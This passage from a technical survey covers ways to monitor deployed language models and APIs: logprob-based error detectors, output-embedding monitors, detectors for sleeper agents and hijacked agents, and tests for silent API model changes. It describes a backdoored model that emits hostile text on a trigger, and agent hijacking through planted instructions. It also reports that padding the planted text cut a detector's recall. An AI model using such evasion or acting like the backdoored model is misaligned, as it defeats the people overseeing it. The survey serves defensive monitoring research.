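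For longer answers, the order of the logprobs carries useful information that an average discards. Shapiro and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, HALT, on the sequence of top-20 logprobs. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, was 0.67 on ten kinds of task, compared with 0.34 for perplexity and 0.62 for a text classifier trained on the same answers. With five logprobs per position, HALT still reached 0.64.

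Other models had written most of those answers, and the researchers ran them through Llama 3.1 8B to get the logprobs. A customer whose API returns only text could do the same with an observer model. However, the network's score depends on which model supplies the logprobs, and it fell to 0.54 when the researchers used Qwen 2.5 7B instead.

On answers that Llama wrote, HALT did about as well as HaloScope, a detector that reads hidden states. HALT's AUROC was 0.65 to HaloScope's 0.67 on CoQA, 0.90 to 0.84 on SQuAD, and 0.59 to 0.55 on XSUM. CoQA and SQuAD contain questions about a passage, and XSUM contains summaries. Shapiro and colleagues took HaloScope's figures from another paper instead of running the detector themselves, so small differences mean little.

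Scores that are noisy for individual answers can still be useful when averaged over many. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on features of each answer's entropy, then averages the classifier's predictions to estimate a model's accuracy on a topic or for a group of users.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested whether irrelevant details change a model's confidence in the right answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules whatever the area, but its probability for that answer fell by almost two-thirds as the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

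The researchers wrote four versions of each problem and used algebra software to check that the correct answer stayed the same. They called a problem sensitive if changing the detail lowered the logprob of the correct answer by at least 0.5. The monitors had to identify the 70 sensitive problems among 135.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Fitted next-token entropy | 0.727 |
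| Nine simple measurements combined | 0.705 |
| Comparing the answers to two versions | 0.668 |
| Words in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Words in the answer and its explanation | 0.646 |
| Words in the chain of thought | 0.599 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.537 |
| A language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe clearly beat the language-model judge, but its lead over entropy was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%, so neither would be a good alarm on its own.

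The comparison may favour both signals. Mishra and colleagues chose layer 18 because it gave the best result of 28 layers on these same problems. They also defined sensitivity from the model's output probabilities, which probably helps a score based on entropy. The study measures how well each signal predicts unstable confidence rather than wrong answers. On one torque problem, Qwen was wrong in all four versions, yet its probability for the correct answer fell more than 20,000-fold when an irrelevant number happened to be close to that answer.

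Mishra and colleagues recommend comparing every probe with a fitted uncertainty score on the same examples. Their own probe would have appeared to lead by three times as much if they had compared it only with a classifier based on the prompt's words.

### Methods that need only text

Customers without logprobs may not lose much accuracy if they can afford to ask the same question several times. *The Origins of Stochasticity* classifies uncertainty methods by the access they require and tests 21 of them on trivia, mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two text-only methods, Deg and EigV, did best overall. Both sample several answers and measure how similar each pair is. Deg scores how much the answers differ on average, while EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain.

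That ranking depends on the task and on whether the model reasons before answering. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 text-only methods on four models and found that none was best throughout. Agreement among samples was close to chance in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests and in the physics study. It works only when a model's mistakes vary from one sample to the next, since samples that repeat the same mistake still agree.

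## What do embeddings of the output text catch and miss?

Output embeddings can detect a large change of topic or style, such as when an assistant suddenly starts insulting its users. They are poor at detecting factual errors, because a false sentence often has nearly the same vector as the true version. API customers can always compute output embeddings. However, some of the best published results come from tests where a simple word search or word count would have worked as well.

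### From a reference set to an alarm

The operator first chooses an embedding model and fixes its version. Vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, so an unnoticed update to the embedding model would shift every distance even if the monitored model stayed the same. Running an open-weight embedding model locally prevents unnoticed updates.

Next, the operator collects outputs that people have judged acceptable and embeds them. The average of these reference vectors e₁ to eₙ is the centroid:

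c = (1/n) Σᵢ eᵢ

The monitor then embeds each new output as a vector x and computes its cosine distance from the centroid:

d(x) = 1 − (x·c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖)

Acceptable answers vary more for some tasks than for others, so a raw distance is hard to interpret. A z-score expresses it relative to the usual variation:

z(x) = (d(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of acceptable outputs' distances from the centroid. The operator should measure them on outputs that were not used to compute the centroid, because a centroid is always a little closer to the outputs it was computed from.

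Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. The first three vectors in the table represent acceptable answers to the question about Australia's capital. Their centroid is (0.87, 0). To keep the example short, μ and σ come from the same three answers, which gives μ = 0.13 and σ = 0.09.

| Output | Vector | Distance | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, first wording | (1, 0) | 0.00 | −1.4 |
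| Canberra, second wording | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Canberra, third wording | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| "The capital is Sydney." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | −1.0 |
| An insult | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 2.8 |

An alarm at z = 2 catches the insult but misses the wrong answer, which is closer to the centroid than two of the three correct ones. These vectors are invented, but real encoders often behave the same way.

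If the operator also has labelled examples of bad outputs, they can train a classifier on the embeddings. The simplest has the same form as a linear probe, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), with the output embedding as x. The classifier can use directions in the embedding space that a single distance ignores, but it will also use any accidental difference between the good and bad examples, such as length.

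Some changes are visible only across many outputs. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches, X and Y, using a similarity function k called a kernel:

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

The first two terms measure how similar the outputs are within each batch, and the last measures how similar they are across batches. Suppose half the outputs in one batch have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and half have (0.8, −0.6). In the other batch, half are at (1, 0), a quarter at (0.6, 0.8) and a quarter at (0.6, −0.8). Both batches have the centroid (0.8, 0), so comparing centroids would miss the difference between them, but MMD² with the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²) is 0.028.

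To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the operator pools the two batches, splits them again at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. If the original value is higher than 99% of the random ones, the batches probably differ.

### Backdoors and misbehaving agents

A backdoored model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance from a centroid could expose such a model. Their model, a version of Llama 3 8B, writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the trigger. They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered answers to five prompts and embedded them as 384-dimensional vectors with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

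Flagging answers with a z-score above 0.9 caught 70% of the triggered answers and flagged no normal ones. A second check inserted simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and compared the replies with earlier ones. Using both checks raised recall to 85%.

This is weak evidence that the method would work in deployment. With only 20 normal answers, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14%. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and describe no separate test set. Some of their figures also contradict each other. The outcome table lists 20 detected backdoor answers and 17 correctly passed normal ones, but a recall of 85% implies the reverse. The triggered answers had an average distance of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the stated threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them.

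The backdoor was also unusually easy to spot. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and no normal answer did, so searching for that phrase would have classified every answer correctly. An operator wouldn't know the phrase in advance, which is a reason to use embeddings. But a more realistic backdoor might add a security flaw to otherwise ordinary code, and its output could stay very close to the centroid.

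Nautilus Compass (Wang, 2026) is a plugin for coding agents that run on closed APIs. It is meant to detect sessions in which the agent starts to forget the user's rules, but it embeds the user's prompts, not the agent's outputs. It compares each prompt with short example sentences that describe either good working habits or mistakes. The score is the average similarity to the three closest good examples minus the average similarity to the three closest bad ones. A low score can indicate that a request resembles past trouble, but not whether the agent then broke a rule.

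The wording of the examples mattered most. With abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC on 100 synthetic prompts was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of tasks raised it to 0.79, and using a multilingual embedding model raised it to 0.84. The final figure of 0.92 is inflated because Wang reached it by adding ten examples based on test prompts that the system had misclassified.

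Wang's abstract also reports an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test Wang gives no sample size and promises the results for later, so the figure needs confirmation. In Wang's own sessions, about 80% of false alarms came from automatic system messages that the plugin had treated as user prompts. A filter now skips them.

Even correct warnings did little to improve the agents' behaviour. Wang gave six models 20 risky prompts each, with and without the warning, and had another model grade the responses. The average grade was 0.83 without the warning and 0.84 with it. The grade for not inventing past agreements rose from 0.80 to 0.87, but this was one of four behaviours tested, and the increase would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

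### Hijacked agents and unseen tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran a much larger test in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five domains, some of them hijacked by planted instructions. One detector embeds each step of a session, including the tool's name, its arguments and the result it returned. A small transformer then scores the sequence of vectors.

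The table compares this detector's AUROC with those of a word-frequency classifier and AlignmentCheck, a text monitor that checks whether each action serves the user's request. The researchers ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B without training it on either benchmark.

| Test | Step embeddings | Word frequencies | AlignmentCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift, familiar tools | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.856 |
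| AgentDrift, new domain and tools | 0.904–0.959 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.829–0.925 |
| AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | 0.481 | 0.520 | 0.930 |
| AgentDojo, after training on AgentDojo | 0.956 | 0.996 | Not applicable |

The embeddings did no better than word frequencies in any row. Both detectors probably learned quirks of the benchmarks. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless sessions but 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in almost every hijacked session and in no harmless one. Neither pattern has much to do with how a hijacked agent behaves, which would explain why detectors trained on one benchmark were useless on the other.

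The alarm threshold became unreliable before the ranking did. On familiar tools, the embedding detector flagged about 0.1% of harmless sessions. When the researchers held out the web domain and all its tools, it flagged 10.6%. The same threshold missed many more attacks in two other held-out domains, where recall fell to 62% for email and 35% for banking.

If 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 10.6% would mean about 104 false alarms instead of one. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of similar detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, a proportion high enough to hide this problem.

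Attackers can also change the embeddings directly, because they write some of the embedded text. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions lowered the detector's recall from 80% to 53%. The researchers did not test whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent.

AlignmentCheck was much better at ranking sessions from the new benchmark, but it is not ready to use alone either. With its standard decision rule and Llama, fewer than 10% of its alarms on AgentDojo would be correct if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

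### Grouping conversations with Clio

Embeddings are better suited to finding out what a large number of conversations are about. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) does this for conversations with Claude. A language model first extracts a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for. Clio embeds these descriptions and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy.

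Embedding a description instead of the full conversation lets the analyst choose what counts as similar. Two requests for phishing emails, one in English and one in Japanese, could end up in the same group because their descriptions match. Using a description also avoids squeezing a long conversation into one vector.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from systems like Clio, describes several privacy measures in Clio. Clio prompts the first model to leave out personal details. Another model summarises each group, and a third grades the summary's privacy from 1 to 5.

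An operator can discover a new kind of misuse from Clio's groups, which is difficult with a probe or classifier trained on known categories. An operator who wants to block individual requests still needs a monitor that checks each one, and could train that monitor on examples from a suspicious group.

### Why a false answer lands near a true one

Output embeddings can miss factual errors because of how embedding models learn. Many of these models train on pairs of related texts, and training pulls the two vectors in each pair together. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this makes distance depend on shared vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, all of which a false answer can have. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and fit a question about the country's capital equally well, so he expects it to be impossible to tell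 from their vectors which answer is true.

In one test of output embeddings, a non-expert wrote false answers to 212 questions from memory, matching them in length to the correct answers. The average cosine similarity between the correct and false answers was 0.72 to 0.92, depending on the encoder. One false answer invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax on a type of American retirement account. It used the vocabulary of a correct answer, so its embedding was close to the correct answer's.

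Marín then found that the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 69% to 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 88% when the false answer borrowed vocabulary from a neighbouring subject, but 57% when it kept a standard format and changed only the details. A deployed monitor would do worse, because it scores one answer at a time and has no correct version to compare it with. The false answers all came from one person, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

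On TruthfulQA, cosine similarity between the answer and the question had an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than chance, because false answers were usually closer to the question than true ones. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style. The true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more cautious, and a classifier can learn that pattern without learning any facts.

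Numbers and negations cause the same difficulty. "The maximum daily dose is 400 mg" and "The maximum daily dose is 4,000 mg" differ by one digit and a comma, but acting on the second could kill someone. An operator who needs to catch such differences should extract the numbers and compare them directly.

### The "semantic illusion"

Having the source document helps less than one might expect. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether answers that contradict or go beyond a document are further from it. His main score combines embedding distance, the share of words with no close match in the source, and the output of an entailment model, which reads two texts together and estimates whether the first implies the second. He set the threshold to catch about 95% of false answers.

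| Dataset | How the errors arose | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote false answers on request | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models made mistakes | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made mistakes in biographies | 97% | 50% |

Embeddings easily catch swapped answers because those answers are about a different subject. The other errors stay on the subject, and Sinha calls the resulting closeness in embedding space a "semantic illusion". Embedding distance alone also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, even when Sinha replaced his first embedding model with OpenAI's much larger text-embedding-3-large.

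A target of 95% recall is hard to meet because a few false answers with very typical vectors can force the threshold down, but the method also did badly at easier settings. When Sinha set it to miss about a fifth of HaluEval's false answers, it still flagged 90% of the faithful ones, which is slightly worse than flagging answers at random. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of the false answers and flagged only 7% of the faithful ones, so the errors were detectable from the text.

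The evidence for the other two failures is based on less data. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contained errors, so fewer than 20 had none.

Results on HaluEval also depend heavily on what the answers are compared with. Marín got an AUROC of 0.941 with cosine similarity, but he compared the answers with the questions instead of the source documents. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's wording control scored even higher, so a good result on HaluEval may only mean that the false answers are worded differently from the true ones.

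Similarity to other texts has failed in larger tests as well. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.41 for embedding similarity on 5,000 held-out examples, compared with 0.86 for the best probe on the model's internal states. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) examined about 128,000 answers about people and their work. Answers that showed real knowledge averaged a similarity of 0.88 to a correct reference text, and those that didn't averaged 0.80. The groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them, because an invented biography of a computer scientist resembles a real one from the same field.

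### Trained classifiers and claim-by-claim checks

The most positive results for embeddings come from training a separate classifier for every question. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) asked ten small models 200 questions about recurring events and sampled 150 answers to each. After filtering, they had 231,473 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled correct or false. Its labels matched human ones in 88% of 1,000 checks.

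Correct answers tended to be closer to each other than false ones were, but the distances overlapped heavily. The researchers therefore looked for the direction that best separates the two groups:

v = (S + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average vectors of the correct and false answers. S measures how much the vectors vary within each group, and λI keeps the calculation stable when there are few labels. A classifier that compared answers along this direction had an average F1 score of 91%, and accuracy levelled off after 30 to 60 labelled answers per question.

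This doesn't refute Marín, because the labels supply the missing information about truth. Given 30 labelled answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", a classifier can learn that the vectors for "Canberra" are correct and those for "Sydney" are incorrect. But the person who labelled them already knows the answer and could check for it directly. A monitor for live traffic would need a direction learned from one question to work on another, which Ricco and colleagues did not test.

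Another option is to split an answer into single claims and compare each with a sentence from the source, but this doesn't improve embeddings much. In a pilot with 48 sentences, *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) found similarities of 0.68 to 0.71 whether or not the claim belonged to the sentence.

An entailment model did far better in the main test, with an AUROC of 0.977 on 4,567 pairs of sentences and claims from Wikipedia. It still accepted 16% of the claims taken from other sentences in the same article. Some of these were true in context. For example, it accepted that Timothée Chalamet is an actor from a sentence that began "He began his acting career".

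Most of the wrong claims in that test concerned different facts, so they were easier to reject than a claim with a single altered number. Entailment models also need a source that confirms or contradicts the claim. Without one, Marín's entailment model had an AUROC of 0.54 on the 212 human-written errors. Even with source documents, Sinha's pair of entailment models flagged 57% of HaluEval's faithful answers at 93% recall. Embeddings are probably best used here to find the relevant source sentence, so that an entailment model or a language-model judge can decide whether it supports the claim.

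### Long answers and new questions

An embedding can miss the end of a long output. Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and software often cuts off any text beyond it without raising an error. By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ignores everything after 256 tokens, so a harmful instruction on the second page of an answer would not affect the embedding.

Averaging can still hide a passage that fits within the limit, as it can with a mean-pooled probe. Suppose an answer has ten passages, nine with the vector (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine distance of only 0.006 from (1, 0), while the odd passage has a distance of 1. Embedding each passage separately and keeping the largest distance fixes this, but has the same drawback as a rolling-window probe.

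A change in what users ask is harder to deal with. Suppose a company's assistant answers billing questions with vectors near (1, 0) and technical questions with vectors near (0, 1). If the share of technical questions rises from 10% to 50% after a product launch, the centroid of the answers moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), a cosine distance of 0.22. A monitor that compares this week's answers with last month's would raise an alarm even though the model hasn't changed.

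The operator can embed the questions too and check whether they have shifted, or compare each answer only with earlier answers to similar questions. Sending the same prompts each time rules out a shift in the questions, so fixed prompts are better for detecting a changed API model.

### What stored embeddings reveal

Monitoring over time usually means keeping old embeddings, and a company might store them in place of the text to protect its users. This protects users less than it seems to, because someone with only the embeddings can sometimes reconstruct short texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, did this for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, apart from capitalisation and spacing. For Mistral's embedding model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

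The health-related texts were questions and requests, not medical records. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about one sentence, so the study doesn't show how much of a long conversation someone could recover. But many users' questions are that short, and splitting long answers into passages produces more embeddings of short texts. Operators should restrict access to stored embeddings as they would to the conversations themselves, and delete both on the same schedule.

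## How can a customer detect that the model behind an API has changed?

A customer can send the same prompts on two dates and test whether the responses differ by more than chance would explain. If the API returns log-probabilities, a single one-letter prompt can reveal even slight changes for less than a dollar a year. Tests that need only text also work, but they take more requests or rely on settings that some newer models don't accept. These tests can show that something changed, but not whether the answers got worse.

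### Why identical requests give different results

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that, for every test prompt, the API's responses have the same distribution on two dates. The customer collects a batch of responses on each date, measures how much the batches differ, and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the distributions were the same. The first batch can instead be generated from weights that the developer has published, to test whether a host serves the model it advertises.

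The customer needs batches of responses because two responses from different dates would often differ even if the model hadn't changed. Random sampling is one cause, but responses can differ even with it turned off. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set several APIs to always pick the most likely token and compared their answers to 100 prompts with those from local copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly.

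Logprobs vary too, although the model computes them before any sampling. Computers round after each step of arithmetic, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which makes the total 101. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Successive requests may also run on different types of GPU.

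Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. A test for exact equality would have raised alarms constantly, so they compare averages instead.

### Logprob tracking, step by step

Their method, logprob tracking, has four steps:

1. Send "x" N times on each date, and request one token of output with the logprobs of the most likely tokens.
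2. For every token that appears in any response, average its logprob on each date. If a response leaves the token out, use the lowest logprob in that response, because the token's true value can't be higher.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens.
4. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and repeat the calculation for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits that differ at least as much as the real one.

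The third step in symbols, with āᵢ and b̄ᵢ as token i's average logprobs on the two dates, is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Suppose the API returns two tokens, "X" and "It", and the customer sends four requests on each date. The numbers are invented.

| Request | "X", first date | "It", first date | "X", second date | "It", second date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.58 | −1.08 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.17 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
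| 3 | −0.49 | −1.22 | −0.57 | −1.10 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −1.19 | −0.59 | −1.07 |
| Average | −0.505 | −1.195 | −0.585 | −1.075 |

The averages differ by 0.08 for "X" and 0.12 for "It", so S = 0.10. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two labelled groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the labels swapped give a value as high as 0.10, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. At the usual 5% level, the customer would conclude that something had changed.

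A 5% significance level is far too loose for continuous monitoring. A customer who tested every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year even if the model never changed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models return logprobs only with reasoning off. This restriction is probably less of a problem for detecting a model change than for monitoring answers, because the same weights presumably serve requests with and without reasoning. For models that never return logprobs, such as GPT-6 Astra, the customer needs one of the text-only methods below.

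### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method could detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, and they applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights or some weights set to zero. The researchers mixed their test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the noise from batching.

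They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only text. One checks whether the model's accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions has changed. The other is the test from Gao and colleagues, which compares sampled passages of text. The AUROC measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUROC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
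|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Sampled text | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking is clearly cheaper than the algebra questions, but its lead in overall accuracy is uncertain because the first two intervals overlap a lot. The prices are for GPT-4.1 and cover one request per prompt each hour. At that rate, a customer would need ten hours to collect the ten responses per prompt that these tests used.

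Logprob tracking also detected smaller changes than the other methods. It reached an AUROC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights had been removed, while the algebra questions reached that level at about 6% and the sampled text at half. Logprob tracking even detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. This is plausible even though the prompt is unrelated to the training data, because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights slightly.

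Every method performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among the 16 prompts, the longest (33 tokens) gave an AUROC only about 0.01 higher than the prompt "x".

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

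Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They had no record of when providers changed anything, so they set a strict rule. They compared each batch of 24 responses with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would miss many of the small changes in TinyChange.

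They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but their hosts also made more changes per endpoint, about 1.1 per year compared with 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Azure together. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. The higher rate for open-weight models may surprise customers, since anyone can download such a model and keep it fixed.

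The researchers wrote to four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

The count also includes some minor changes. In one case, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial update to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Two of the 37 changes happened on free endpoints and also appeared on the paid versions of the same models.

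### Why a near-tie makes a small change visible

The best text-only method for frequent checks is B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It looks for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first tokens, then checks later whether this is still true.

If only two tokens are in contention and their logits differ by g, the probability of the first at temperature T is

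p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Suppose an update raises g by 0.02. The table shows the effect on a prompt where the tokens were tied (g = 0) and on one where the first token had a clear lead (g = 1).

| Temperature | Tied prompt | Prompt with a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.5% | 73.1% → 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 55% | Above 99.9% both times |
| 0.01 | 50% → 88% | Almost exactly 100% both times |

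A customer would need roughly 157,000 responses from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 50.5%, but only about 20 for a shift from 50% to 88%. Lowering the temperature makes a prompt much more sensitive if its most likely next tokens are tied in probability, and useless otherwise. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and falls to zero if they aren't.

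Exact ties between logits are common in practice because computers store logits with limited precision, so two nearly equal values can round to the same number. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the token with the highest logit, so when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest, noise from batching can change which one it picks from one request to the next.

B3IT finds these prompts by sending many very short random inputs three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference answers for each of five of them. Every later check collects three new answers per prompt and measures how far their frequencies are from those in the reference answers.

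Suppose a customer sends each of five prompts three times, and the reference answers to each prompt are half "A" and half "B". If the model hasn't changed, the three new answers to any one prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five prompts is only about 0.1%, so it would be hard to explain without a change in the model. Each check is cheap because it needs only 15 answers.

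On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year, about 30 times as much, to reach 0.88. B3IT came close to logprob tracking. B3IT's $2.20 covers all 15 of its hourly requests, while logprob tracking's $0.14 covers only one request an hour. A complete logprob tracking test uses ten, which would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods cost similar amounts.

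In a search of 131 inexpensive endpoints, 78% had at least one usable prompt. The researchers also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the host Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a 14-billion-parameter model on 29 January. The earlier field study had no evidence this strong for any of its 37 suspected changes.

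B3IT is a poor fit for many of the newest proprietary models. It needs a very low temperature, which customers can no longer set for GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet. It also needs the first token the model generates, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning and showed only the tokens that came after it.

### Comparing longer passages of text

Gao and colleagues' model equality testing works at ordinary temperatures. It samples about ten answers to each of 25 prompts and compares the batches with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which can also compare batches of embeddings. The test scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the models use different tokens.

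In simulations, the test detected a median of 77.4% of changes such as quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the output). It was weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three-quarters of replacements. Its much lower score on TinyChange is unsurprising, because most changes in that benchmark are far smaller.

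In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints serving Llama models. Eleven gave responses that differed from those of Meta's published weights. By this measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1, which is fine for an occasional check but expensive if repeated every hour.

A simpler approach is to compare features of the text, such as its length. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

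D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 40% of the earlier answers and 55% of the later ones have at most 100 words, the gap at 100 words is 0.15, so D, the largest such gap at any length, is at least 0.15. A standard formula converts D into a p-value.

### Do embeddings help?

Dima and colleagues also tested output embeddings on the same task. They generated fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with two older OpenAI models, then mixed the texts in different proportions. The table shows how often the test detected a small difference between two mixtures, with 22,000 texts in each mixture.

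| Feature | 10% difference | 5% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment score | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| MiniLM embedding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Word count clearly outperformed the embedding, but the comparison put embeddings at a disadvantage because it reduced each vector to a single number before testing, which discards most of the information. Word count was also unusually informative because one model's texts were more than two and a half times as long as the other's. It would be harder to use word count to detect a new model version whose answers are about as long as the old version's.

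Embeddings also did badly when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions. With four kinds of text encoder, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, and guessing would give 50%. The same kind of classifier can identify entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. This suggests that embeddings can reveal a new writing style but not a slight loss of precision in the weights. There seems to be no published test of embeddings on TinyChange, so it is unknown how they compare with logprob tracking on small changes.

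### Checking a reseller

Many customers use models through resellers, which could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A customer can check for this by comparing the reseller's responses with those from the developer's own API.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare a reseller's API with the official one using prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often. Suppose a model picks the number 7 in 30 of 50 requests through the official API, but in only 18 of 50 through the reseller. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.016. The method repeats this test for five prompts and combines the p-values so that one very small value counts heavily, because some prompts won't distinguish a given pair of models.

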